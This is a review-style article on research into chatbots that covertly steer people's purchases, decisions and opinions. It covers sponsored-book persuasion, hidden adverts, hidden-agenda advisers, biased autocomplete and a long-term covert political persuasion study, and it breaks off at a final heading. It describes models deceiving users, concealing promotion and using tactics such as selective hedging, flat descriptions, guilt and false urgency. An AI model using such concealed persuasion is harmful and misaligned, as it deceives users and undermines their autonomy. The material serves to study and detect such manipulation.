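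There is hardly any evidence on reverse psychology by language models. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a chatbot can steer people this way, or whether it can learn who tends to do the opposite of what it recommends. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) studies reactance to different styles of chatbot feedback, not the use of reactance to steer people. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) is a theoretical study of an adviser whose client may also consult an AI system. If the adviser wants the client to settle on 50 and the AI recommends 70, the adviser might recommend 30 to compensate. This resembles reverse psychology because the adviser recommends something other than what they want, but it relies on both recommendations partly persuading the client.

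A shop's chatbot that remembers customers would have the data to identify contrarians, though it might need a lot of it. If a customer rejects 7 of 10 recommendations, each between two options, that record is only about 2.3 times as likely from a contrarian who rejects 70% of recommendations as from someone who ignores the advice and agrees with it half the time by chance. If she rejects 28 of 40, it is about 27 times as likely. She may also have rejected the recommendations because they were bad. To rule that out, the shop would have to choose at random which option to recommend.

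Fitzsimons and Lehmann suggested in 2004 that online retailers might track which customers react against recommendations, and perhaps stop giving them recommendations. A less scrupulous retailer could use the same records to choose which customers to warn off a product it wants them to buy.

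## Chatbots that steer purchases and personal decisions

A shop that wants Ruth to buy the family saga can have its chatbot recommend it, without relying on her contrary streak. Researchers have tested this kind of steering several times since 2024, and the share of people who noticed ranges from under a tenth to about three fifths, depending on how the chatbot behaved and what the researchers asked.

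The highest figure comes from one of the earliest experiments, in which Werner and colleagues used GPT-4 to build a shopping assistant that pushed one of two products. Afterwards, 61% of participants thought the assistant had been trying to influence their choice. The direction of the push still decided the choice of about 36% of people. The effect was stronger among people who hadn't noticed the push, but it was also clear among those who had. With only two products to compare, a lopsided description is probably fairly easy to spot. The purchase was also hypothetical, and the assistant always pushed one of the products, so we don't know how many people would have suspected an honest assistant.

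### The book experiment

Salvi and colleagues ran a much larger and more realistic test in January and February 2026. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and had each of them choose one to receive afterwards from a catalogue of 5,495 well-rated titles. (After the experiment, the researchers found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid participants the price instead.) For each person, the software randomly selected a fifth of the books they saw and treated them as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and someone choosing at random would take one 20% of the time.

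Each participant shopped in one of five conditions:

- search placement, where an ordinary search page listed ten books at a time with two sponsored ones at the top;
- chat placement, where a chatbot showed five books at a time with the sponsored one first, and every book kept its catalogue description;
- persuasion, where the chatbot wrote its own descriptions and had orders to push the sponsored book strongly and never admit it;
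- labelled persuasion, where the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products, and sponsored books carried the label "Sponsored";
- concealed persuasion, where the chatbot also had orders to avoid raising suspicion, for instance by describing all the books at similar length.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when it appeared in search results and 26.8% when it appeared in a chat, a gap that could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people raised the figure to 61.2%.

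With the warning and labels, 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points fewer than without them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the uncertainty ranged from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about one. The labels may have helped somewhat, but the experiment was too small to tell. Concealment reduced sponsored choices much more, because the chatbot had to hold back to avoid suspicion. Only 40.7% of people in that condition chose a sponsored book, still twice the rate expected from blind choice.

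Each chatbot user got one of five leading models of the time, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3.2. When the models were instructed to persuade, the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. These differences could be due to chance, because there were only about 80 people per model in each condition. All five models followed their instructions. But in the two conditions that kept the persuasion secret, those instructions stated that participants had agreed to be deceived, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would do the same for an ordinary shop that didn't give that assurance.

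### How many readers noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who had then marked the books they thought were favoured. Each participant's score is the share of their marked books that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias, and detection accuracy is the average of these scores. A participant who marked two books, one of them sponsored, would score 50%.

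| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Accuracy of those who noticed | Detection accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

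When the chatbot tried to persuade them, fewer than a quarter of readers reported any bias, but those who did could usually say which books it favoured. This pattern was slightly weaker when the chatbot concealed its aim. Few readers suspected a bias they couldn't identify, so the low overall scores come mainly from people who reported nothing.

The results look different in the two placement conditions, where about one person in nine reported bias. In the search group, only 24.4% of the books these people marked were sponsored, compared with about 20% expected from guessing. Most of them were probably reacting to something other than the sponsored books, perhaps search results that ignored what they had asked for. These are not quite false alarm rates, because every condition included some promotion, and people who objected to the order of the search results had a valid complaint.

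The books that people marked show that some of them, though not many, had seen exactly what the chatbot was doing under concealed persuasion. A researcher who counted only the yes answers might miss this, because the share of people in that condition who reported any bias (59 of 403, or 14.6%) was statistically indistinguishable from the rates in the placement conditions.

In the labelled condition, everyone had read a warning and every sponsored book had a label, yet 60% of people said they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people registered the label without connecting it to the way the chatbot was arguing. The wording of the question allows a simpler explanation. If the bookshop marks the saga as sponsored and someone then asks Ruth whether the recommendations were biased, she might well say no because the shop was open about it. More people therefore probably saw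 the labels than the 39.9% who said yes.

Most participants reported nothing, even though they also had more reason for suspicion than most shoppers. All of them had told the recruitment site that they were willing to take part in studies involving deception. Before the shopping task, they had rated how much they agreed that AI systems might influence their decisions more than they realised.

### What the chatbots wrote

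The readers who missed the persuasion did so despite many signs of it in the text. Salvi and colleagues had three AI models check the book descriptions in 1,207 persuasion conversations for eleven tactics, and counted a tactic only when all three models agreed it was present. Under plain persuasion, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's own tastes 65 percentage points more often, and wrote roughly 67 more words about them. Outright false claims were rare, and were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books.

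The chatbots also talked the other books down. They added caveats such as "it's not for everyone" to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. These two tactics were the most closely associated with success. When the chatbot hedged about every book except the sponsored one, the reader was an estimated 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book than when it treated all the books alike. The equivalent estimates were 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the reader's tastes. Praise had no clear link with success, but the chatbots praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, so there was little to compare.

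These are correlations, because the chatbots chose their tactics as they went along. A reader who was already starting to like the sponsored book may have led the chatbot to respond with more enthusiasm, which would produce the same pattern even if the tactics had no effect.

If the tactics did work, this helps to explain why so few people noticed. Ruth can see the four warm sentences about the saga and question them. To notice that the chatbot undersold the detective story, she has to realise that it could have written four warm sentences about that book too, instead of one dull one. A caveat about the detective story may even look like honesty, since a salesman who admits faults in his stock seems more trustworthy than one who praises everything.

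When the chatbots were told to be subtle, they cut back on the more obvious differences. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and the gap in appeals to the reader's tastes from 65 to 33. The gap in hedging fell less, from 55 points to 38. The chatbots also didn't fully follow the instruction to write similar amounts about every book. Sponsored books still got 29 more words on average, a difference a reader could have seen by comparing the entries side by side.

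### A book or a dollar

People whom a chatbot had merely worn down might be glad to get rid of the book they chose, so Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their book or swap it for a dollar. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again.

| Condition | Kept the book before the explanation | Kept it afterwards | Change in points |
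|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
| Persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
| Labelled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

Before the explanation, people in the persuasion conditions were at least as likely to keep their book as people in the placement conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. The result does count against the idea that people had given in just to end the conversation. But the conviction can't have been very strong in any condition, since more than 60% of people gave up a book for one dollar when the average catalogue price was $7.40. In a pilot, nearly everyone accepted an offer of two dollars. Weak preferences like these ought to be the easiest to steer. The percentages also combine people who had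 chosen sponsored books with people who hadn't, so they don't isolate the people the chatbot had persuaded.

Under plain persuasion, 26 of the 404 participants gave up their book for the dollar after the explanation, and five switched from the dollar to a book. With search placement, 10 gave up their book and five switched to one, a difference that could easily be chance. Most people who had kept their book still kept it, but this doesn't settle whether the choice was their own.

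The drop was just as large in the labelled condition, where people had already been warned and had seen which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues think these people learned from the explanation, but not from the labels, that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them. Alternatively, some participants in every chat condition may have taken the explanation as a hint that they should object. The smaller drop under chat placement fits this, because there the chatbot had only put a book first.

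The experiment covered one cheap product and a single session. The software chose which books to sponsor at random, so some must have suited the reader badly. A real bookshop would choose whom to target, and if it promoted only plausible matches, it might persuade more people and its favouritism would probably be harder to see.

### Adverts inside answers

People expect a bookshop to sell them something, but they may not expect it of a chatbot they are using to plan meals or write a job application. Microsoft began putting adverts in its Bing chatbot in 2023, and Google and OpenAI have since experimented with them, according to Tang and Shin (2026) in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*. OpenAI has said that advertising will not alter ChatGPT's replies. A chatbot that did let adverts into its replies would promote products in the same sentences that answer the user's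 question.

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that put adverts in its answers, to study how people responded. It looked much like ChatGPT and ran on one of two OpenAI models. It inferred the topic of the conversation and the user's likely interests, then chose one of ten relevant products at random and mentioned it in the answer. A request for a diet plan, for example, might lead to a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app. The 179 participants thought the study was about the chatbot's personality. They completed writing and planning tasks using a version with no adverts, a version with unlabelled adverts, or a version that added a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of answers containing adverts. Conversations in the two versions with adverts contained nearly eight adverts on average.

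About half of the people shown labelled adverts failed to notice them, but it isn't entirely clear what they missed. Tang and colleagues write in their introduction that 49% noticed no adverts, but in their results they say that about half of the people shown labelled adverts hadn't noticed the "Sponsored" icon when asked about it directly. Tang and Shin write that half did not notice "advertising language". Missing a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of an answer is much more ordinary than missing the adverts themselves.

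In each group shown adverts, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant couldn't tell they were adverts "because I felt like it was just giving suggestions". Another noticed LinkedIn Learning, a provider of online courses, but had no concerns because it was a brand people could trust. Missing the advertising was a reasonable mistake, since an honest chatbot might also have suggested LinkedIn Learning, and a single answer doesn't show whether somebody paid for the suggestion.

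Some experienced users noticed the chatbot's advertising at once. One said it was "fairly obvious because most LLMs [large language models] do not do that". This clue would disappear if adverts became common in other chatbots.

In Tang and Shin's study, the group that saw unlabelled adverts on the newer model, GPT-4o, rated its chatbot highest for qualities such as helpfulness and credibility. The groups had only about 30 people each. Tang and Shin write that numerous users preferred the answers with adverts, but each participant used only one version, so nobody compared them directly. People who saw labelled adverts trusted their chatbot less. Once participants knew about the adverts, many called the practice manipulative or intrusive.

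Only three or four people clicked the link on the label, which opened an explanation of the advert and the chatbot's profile of them. More people asked the chatbot why it had mentioned a product, or told it to stop. Twenty-seven participants asked follow-up questions about the advertised products, such as "what is masterclass". These questions show interest, but the study recorded no purchases, and participants' own statements that the chatbot had influenced them are weak evidence that it had. The chatbot advertised whenever it could, and Tang and colleagues think that people might find rarer adverts less intrusive and even harder to spot.

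### Advisers with a hidden agenda

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could steer people towards options that would harm them, whereas the worst outcome in the book experiment was a slightly less suitable novel. Each of the 233 participants worked through three imaginary situations. Some made decisions about money, such as which fitness tracker or weight-loss medicine to buy, while others dealt with emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend or criticism at work.

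Every situation had four options, one good and three harmful. Participants rated each option from 1 to 10 before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an adviser based on GPT-4o. Among the fitness trackers, for example, one harmful option looked like a scam, one had needless features that put it over budget, and one was cheap at first but required a subscription. For the emotional problems, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting without solving anything, and blaming oneself.

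A neutral adviser was instructed to help the user. A manipulative adviser had a secret target among the harmful options. Its instructions set a reward of 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same target and a list of psychological tactics, including guilt trips, charm and false urgency. All three received the user's scores on a short personality test.

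| | Neutral adviser | Hidden agenda | Hidden agenda and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Money: mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: called the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
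| Emotional: mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The manipulative advisers did considerable harm. In money decisions, people shifted to a harmful option about 33 percentage points more often with the hidden-agenda adviser than with the neutral one. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures, 62.3% and 35.8%, which would narrow the gap to about 27 points. These shifts include switches from one harmful option to another, so not everyone who shifted had started with the good option. The manipulative advisers also kept people from improving their choices. People moved to the good option in 31.7% of money decisions with the neutral adviser, compared with about 5% with either manipulative one.

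Most people still called the manipulative advisers helpful, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. These ratings are weak evidence for that, since people can find an adviser helpful and still suspect its motives. In the money decisions, fewer people called the manipulative advisers helpful than called the neutral one helpful.

The spontaneous mentions of an ulterior motive are better evidence, because participants had been asked only about their overall impressions. Almost nobody suspected the neutral adviser of having a secret target, and it had none, though Sabour and colleagues warn that it may have had biases of its own. So the people who suspected the manipulative advisers had probably noticed something real. An open question misses some of those who noticed, so the true rates are likely higher than those in the table.

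The list of tactics seems to have made users more suspicious without making the adviser more persuasive. In the money decisions, the adviser with the list was no better at moving people to harmful options than the adviser that had only a secret target, but 28.9% of its users mentioned an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the other. With about 40 people in each group, that is roughly eleven people against five, so the difference may not be real. The adviser with the list mostly used pleasant tactics. In the emotional conversations, it tried to make the user feel good in 46% of its replies and used guilt in only 5%.

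People were harder to influence on emotional matters, perhaps because they already had views about how to handle a quarrel. They also mentioned ulterior motives less often in these cases, and the differences between the three advisers could be due to chance. It is less obvious who would gain if a person stopped speaking to a friend than who profits from the sale of a fitness tracker.

The scenarios were imaginary and the products unnamed. Participants were deciding for a made-up person, and may have cared less about the result, or thought less hard, than they would about their own money and friends. Excluding anyone with a reported physical or mental illness was responsible, but it left out many of the people one would worry about most.

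### Whether visible tactics do the work

People can detect a manipulator by its tactics only if those tactics are visible. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study of its own model Gemini 3 Pro, counted such tactics and checked whether the chatbot succeeded more often when it used them. The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with a chatbot that was secretly arguing for one side, while a comparison group read equally one-sided cards.

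One version of the chatbot had explicit instructions to use manipulative cues, while the other had only the secret goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or make things up. The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on other people or groups, attempts to make users doubt their surroundings, attempts to make them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. An AI judge counted the cues only in the policy conversations, because the researchers had checked its accuracy only there.

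The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot with explicit instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the other. If cues were spread randomly across replies, a five-reply conversation would contain at least one about 84% of the time with the first chatbot and 37% with the second, so people talking to the first had far more to notice. Yet the two chatbots were about equally effective on policy, with no reliable difference in how often people changed their minds, signed a petition or gave up part of their bonus for a cause.

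The results on the other subjects were less consistent. On investments, the chatbot with explicit instructions more often strengthened a view people already leaned towards, but it was no better at reversing their views or getting them to stake money. On supplements, it reversed more people's preferences than the other chatbot did. Manipulative instructions therefore increased the chatbot's influence on some measures, but nobody counted the cues in those conversations, and something else about the instructions may have made the difference.

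Akbulut and colleagues also compared policy conversations with and without particular cues. People changed their beliefs less often when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it attacked others or tried to make them doubt their surroundings. No cue was significantly linked to what people did afterwards. The chatbot may have appealed to fear and guilt mainly when people were already resisting, in which case those appeals didn't cause its failure to persuade them.

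The study reports no detection rate, so it can't show whether people noticed the cues and discounted them. But it suggests that a person who judges a chatbot by how manipulative it sounds will misjudge how much it is influencing them. Someone watching for guilt trips and scare stories would notice them mostly in conversations where the chatbot was failing to persuade, and could find nothing to object to in a calm, one-sided case for the same policy.

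## AI systems that steer opinions without saying so

Ruth can reread what the chatbot wrote about the family saga and judge whether it was fair. If she later reviews the book online, a writing assistant may offer to finish her sentence about its characters. If she accepts, the words appear under her own name, and she may not think to question them. Email programs and word processors now commonly offer such suggestions, and the language models that write them can favour one side of an argument, whether or not anyone intended it.

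### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans each wrote at least five sentences for a mock online discussion of whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest used a writing assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3. When participants with the assistant paused for about a second and a half, it suggested text in grey, which they could accept word by word. Hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is good for society when assisting one group, and that it is bad when assisting the other.

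Sentences by people who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as sentences by people who wrote unaided. Yet on average, those with the assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction.

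The researchers then asked participants whether the suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced" and whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument.

| | Assistant shared their view | Assistant opposed their view |
|---|---|---|
| Said the suggestions were not reasonable and balanced | 10% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument | 34% | about 20% |

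The suggestions were equally one-sided for everyone, but people who disagreed with them were three times as likely to object as those who agreed. One-sided text apparently looks balanced to a reader who already agrees with it. The comparison is a little unreliable, though, because Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their original opinions only afterwards. People's recollections had shifted slightly towards the assistant's side, much as the students who changed their minds about busing misremembered their original opinions. The assistant may therefore have persuaded some of the people who seemed to agree with it from the start.

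These figures also measure detection imperfectly. Suggestions can be reasonable without being balanced, so people who found them reasonable but one-sided had no answer that fit. Nobody used a balanced assistant, so the false alarm rate is unknown. People who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so some of them may have been right to say that it hadn't influenced them.

Several of the same researchers later tested more divisive subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people in total (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*). Dolan (2026) describes the methods in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions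 of about 24 words that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments first, then wrote without suggestions. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, votes for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded these participants' opinions weeks earlier, so this time they didn't rely on anyone's memory.

People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. Yet roughly three quarters of them called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. In the second experiment, the views of people who wrote unaided didn't shift at all.

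The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions. Both groups received the AI's arguments, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by getting people to put its views into their own writing. But one group read the list once, before writing, whereas the other kept seeing suggestions while working out what to write. This difference in timing may matter as much as whether people put the views into their own writing.

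About 30% of the assistant's users in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, and they also ended up closer to the assistant's position than people who had written unaided. This group was self-selected, but that probably makes the finding stronger. If people tend to refuse suggestions they disagree with, as they did in 2023, those who refused them all probably started further from the assistant's position than average.

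In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, an information scientist on the research team, as saying "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci had expected the warning to work because similar warnings had helped people resist misinformation.

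A warning may do less against suggestions than against false claims. People can reject a claim once they know it is false. But one participant might have seen the suggestion that the death penalty violates a constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, which is a serious argument even if the assistant is biased. To correct for the bias, the writer would have to think of the arguments the assistant left out. People who learned about the bias afterwards had already finished their essays. Science News compares the warning to the standard, fairly weak notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, and Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning beside each suggestion would work better. Warnings about other kinds of AI influence have had mixed results.

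### Judging suggestions instead of forming a view

Even writers who accepted no suggestions had to read them, which may be enough to change what they think about. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people right after they wrote about social media with a biased assistant. The interviewer replayed each session, pausing to ask what the writer had been thinking when a suggestion appeared. The researchers also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, including 462 in which people wrote unaided.

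Psychologists usually describe writing as a process in which people first recall experiences and things they have read about a topic, and then look for words. The assistant interrupted this recall by offering text whenever writers stopped typing, which was often when they were thinking. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Writers went from asking themselves what they thought about social media to asking whether they agreed with a sentence about it. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing.

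Agreeing with a sentence is much easier than coming up with one, and many writers accepted any suggestion that didn't contradict what they meant to say. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong", and the essay ended up arguing the other side. Writers then reworded the suggestions or added examples from their own lives, but usually kept the main idea. Two came to trust the assistant enough to accept sentences without reading them to the end.

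Yet the writers felt in control throughout. One denied having been influenced because they had rejected some suggestions. Another admitted to having moved away from a neutral position but was "fine with it", since any sentence could be taken back. The writers could decide whether to keep each sentence, but they had no control over which sentences the AI suggested and so had little control over which arguments they considered. They also didn't know that the AI was steering this selection.

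A few people noticed the bias. One found the favourable assistant "skewed in its agenda" and decided not to use its suggestions, but then began to argue against the points it raised, as did another writer who disagreed with it. Noticing the bias seems to have protected their opinions, but the suggestions still influenced what they wrote about. Some others recognised that their essays had drifted only when they watched the replay, and the interviewer gave them a strong hint by pausing it at each suggestion.

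The logs contain the same pattern on a larger scale. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or bullying, had about four times the odds of writing about it. If 20 in 100 people would otherwise have mentioned loneliness, quadrupling the odds would raise that to 50 in 100. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when counting only words people had typed themselves, which would raise 20 in 100 to about 29.

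Part of this may be due to the writers influencing the suggestions, because the model continued whatever they had already typed. Someone who had started a sentence about loneliness would get a suggestion about loneliness. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, so the writers' own interests can't explain why people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while people with the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and family.

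The suggestions also took up time. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from its suggestions but finished only about 7.5% faster than people without one. Suggestions were on their screens for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session.

This helps explain how people can shift without accepting any of the assistant's suggested words. It doesn't explain why writing a one-sided essay would change the writer's opinion afterwards, and the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues were not designed to find out. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, to avoid feeling inconsistent. They may also infer their opinions from their essays, or have the assistant's arguments fresher in mind. If any of these explanations is right, a writer who looks for signs of influence in her own thinking will mostly find arguments that she considered and found sound.

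Bhat and colleagues deliberately used a strongly biased assistant that made frequent suggestions. Suggestions that appeared less often, or off to the side of the page, would interrupt people less. Three of the 19 writers found the suggestions irritating throughout, including a trained writer who typed fast to stop them from appearing.

### Picking up an AI's bias

An AI system can influence people without giving them arguments. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this with tasks such as judging the movement of dots. In each round, 120 participants watched a cloud of dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They then decided how much weight to give their own estimate and an algorithm's, before seeing the algorithm's answer. Each person worked with three algorithms in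 turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions.

People gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy its answer, but they still picked up its bias. On average they overestimated by 0.6 points when working alone and by 2.7 points when working with the biased algorithm. That increase, which took no more than 30 rounds, was roughly 8% of the algorithm's own error. Another 50 people worked with the biased algorithm for five times as long, and their bias averaged about 5 points and grew over time.

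At the end, the 120 participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much each algorithm had influenced their answers. They rated the accurate algorithm about a point higher than the biased one, and the biased one no higher than the erratic one. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the accurate algorithm had improved people's judgements about as much as the biased one had distorted them. They conclude that participants were unaware of the biased algorithm's strong effect.

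That goes somewhat further than the evidence. Participants ranked the biased algorithm as less influential than the accurate one, but they didn't say it had left them unaffected. Calling the two effects equal also requires comparing a change in bias with a change in accuracy. Glickman and Sharot did this in two ways and found no significant difference, but that doesn't show the effects were the same size. Participants had also spent the whole task deciding how much weight to give each algorithm, and some may have taken "influenced" to mean how far they had chosen to rely on it. The safest reading is that participants noticed the accurate algorithm's influence, which they had welcomed, more readily than the bias they had absorbed from the other one.

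Another experiment tested whether it matters that people know the source is an AI. Fifty participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They were slightly biased, answering "more sad" 53% of the time when the correct figure was 50%. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time, because a program learning from inconsistent answers can improve its predictions by relying on any bias they contain. New participants then judged faces and saw the program's answer after each judgement. By the last of six blocks, they were answering "more sad" 61% of the time before seeing the program's answer. When the researchers told other participants that the same answers came from a person, the figure reached only 55%.

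Recognising the source as an AI made people more open to its influence, probably because they assumed it was good at the task. That is a sensible reason to learn from it, and people did become more accurate when the algorithm was accurate.

The effect extends beyond laboratory tasks with dots and faces. Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. They showed the images to 50 people for a second and a half at a time. The participants picked the white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of six-person line-ups before seeing the images and in 38% afterwards. A comparison group who looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise. Presumably nobody was steering the participants, so they could have noticed only the effect on their choices, and the researchers didn't ask whether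 they had.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

All of these experiments had people use a biased system for a task directly related to its bias. In ordinary life, people use chatbots to plan trips and fix spreadsheets, so a chatbot instructed to change their politics first needs an occasion to bring politics up. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. When the chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025, people noticed at once.

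Velez and colleagues tested gradual persuasion using a chatbot service with web search, voice and most of the other features of commercial products. 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers then gave 1,422 of them a version with secret instructions about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The chatbot was supposed to argue against each person's existing view of the policy, but only when the conversation had already turned to topics such as jobs, money or taxes, and only in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. A second program checked whether each mention sounded forced and deleted any forced ones in the closing paragraph.

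The other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks. At the end, 632 of them were due to have one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a margin of error from about zero to 0.07. One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have changed the result by an estimated one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

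The main problem was that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert version had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end of the study. Over the full eight weeks, people in this group averaged only about 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side.

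Rarity doesn't fully explain the covert chatbot's smaller effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who had at least one covert conversation that raised basic income shifted by about 0.07 standard deviations, still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot many openings received more than twice as many arguments as those expected to give it few, but shifted no further. A passing mention may have little effect. In a typical covert conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it came to about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

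The effect may also have worn off before the researchers measured it. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to steer them within a day of the final survey, the estimated shift was 0.10 standard deviations, three times the overall figure. But the researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the results, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from the other participants.

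### What those users noticed

Even this restrained chatbot aroused some suspicion. On average, users of the covert version agreed more strongly than users of the ordinary one that it was "trying to persuade" them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (0.12). They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend (0.11 each). But they trusted it no less and sent about as many messages. The four differences only just reach statistical significance after a correction for the number of questions, and Velez and colleagues treat them as exploratory.

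None of these figures is a detection rate. On the five-point scale, the rise in "trying to persuade" was also about 0.13 points, or 13 points among 100 people. Thirteen people might each have moved up by one point. Or three might have gone from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" while hardly anyone else moved, which would mean that a few people fully recognized the persuasion and the rest noticed nothing. Both patterns give roughly the same average, so the average doesn't show how many people noticed. The survey also didn't ask what the chatbot had been trying to persuade people of, so some of those who suspected it may have had the wrong subject in mind.

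The open chatbot was far more obvious than the covert one. People rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than the chatbot that discussed autumn. That is about four standard deviations of suspicion for each standard deviation of opinion change, and the ratio for the covert chatbot is similar. The comparison is rough because the covert chatbot's effect on opinions could easily be zero. The covert chatbot mainly persuaded less and raised less suspicion, with no sign that hiding the argument reduced the suspicion raised by a given amount of persuasion.

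A company that covertly promoted a policy would therefore risk losing some customers for very little influence. Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes in the answers.

In some ways, the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects. They also paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and added features that brought up the economy. A chatbot trying to change views on abortion or immigration would have had fewer chances to raise the subject, and its users would have been harder to persuade.

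In other ways, a determined company could do more than this study did. It could train a model to be persuasive instead of just giving it instructions, supply it with slanted sources, or let it argue more forcefully. It could also spend years steering users who have come to rely on its chatbot, whereas these participants had used theirs for only a month. The participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users. The chatbot's instructions covered only one policy. A general political slant would affect many more conversations, but it would also give auditors more evidence to find.

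### How the results fit together

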